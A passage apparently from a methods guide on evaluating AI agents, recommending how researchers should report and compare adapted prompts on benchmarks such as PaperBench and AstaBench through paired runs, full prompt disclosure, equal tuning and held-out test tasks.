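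Log analysis is limited because researchers have to decide in advance what to look for, some faults appear in only a few runs, and people need to check the language model's judgments. It works best alongside the paired test, because the most useful logs to read are from tasks where the two prompts lead to different results.

### How to report an adapted prompt

Researchers who adapt a prompt could make their comparison much easier to trust by following these steps.

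1. Run the author-provided prompt unchanged, with the original model if it is still available, and compare the result with the published score. A large difference points to a problem with the port, the tools or the grading, and researchers should find it before they test anything new.

2. Run the original and adapted prompts with the same model, tools, limits and judge, on the same tasks. Repeat each at least a few times and publish the result for every task, so that others can do a paired test. Starace and colleagues also recommend several runs for PaperBench, because scores on the same paper vary so much.

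3. Publish both prompts in full and mark every difference as a change to paths, format, working style, budget or information. Include the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any messages that the scaffold sends during the run. Even a new tool name can be a change to the stopping rules, as it was when "submit" became "end task" in BasicAgent.

4. Give every system the same opportunity for tuning, including the baseline. This means the same practice tasks and the same number of trial runs, and the report should state how many versions of each prompt the team tried.

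5. Keep the test tasks out of the tuning. PaperBench comes with two extra papers for development, and AstaBench sets aside 35 CORE-Bench tasks and 50 SUPER tasks. Two papers are very few, so a team working on PaperBench may have to prepare more of its own.

6. Read the logs of all failures, all suspicious passes and all tasks on which the prompts disagree. If the adapted prompt turns out to contain a fault, correct it and rerun every system that used it, not only the one that did badly.

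A team that can't do all of this should at least run the unchanged prompt with its new model. Unlike a score copied from an earlier paper, that baseline separates the benefit of the newer model from the benefit of everything the team added.
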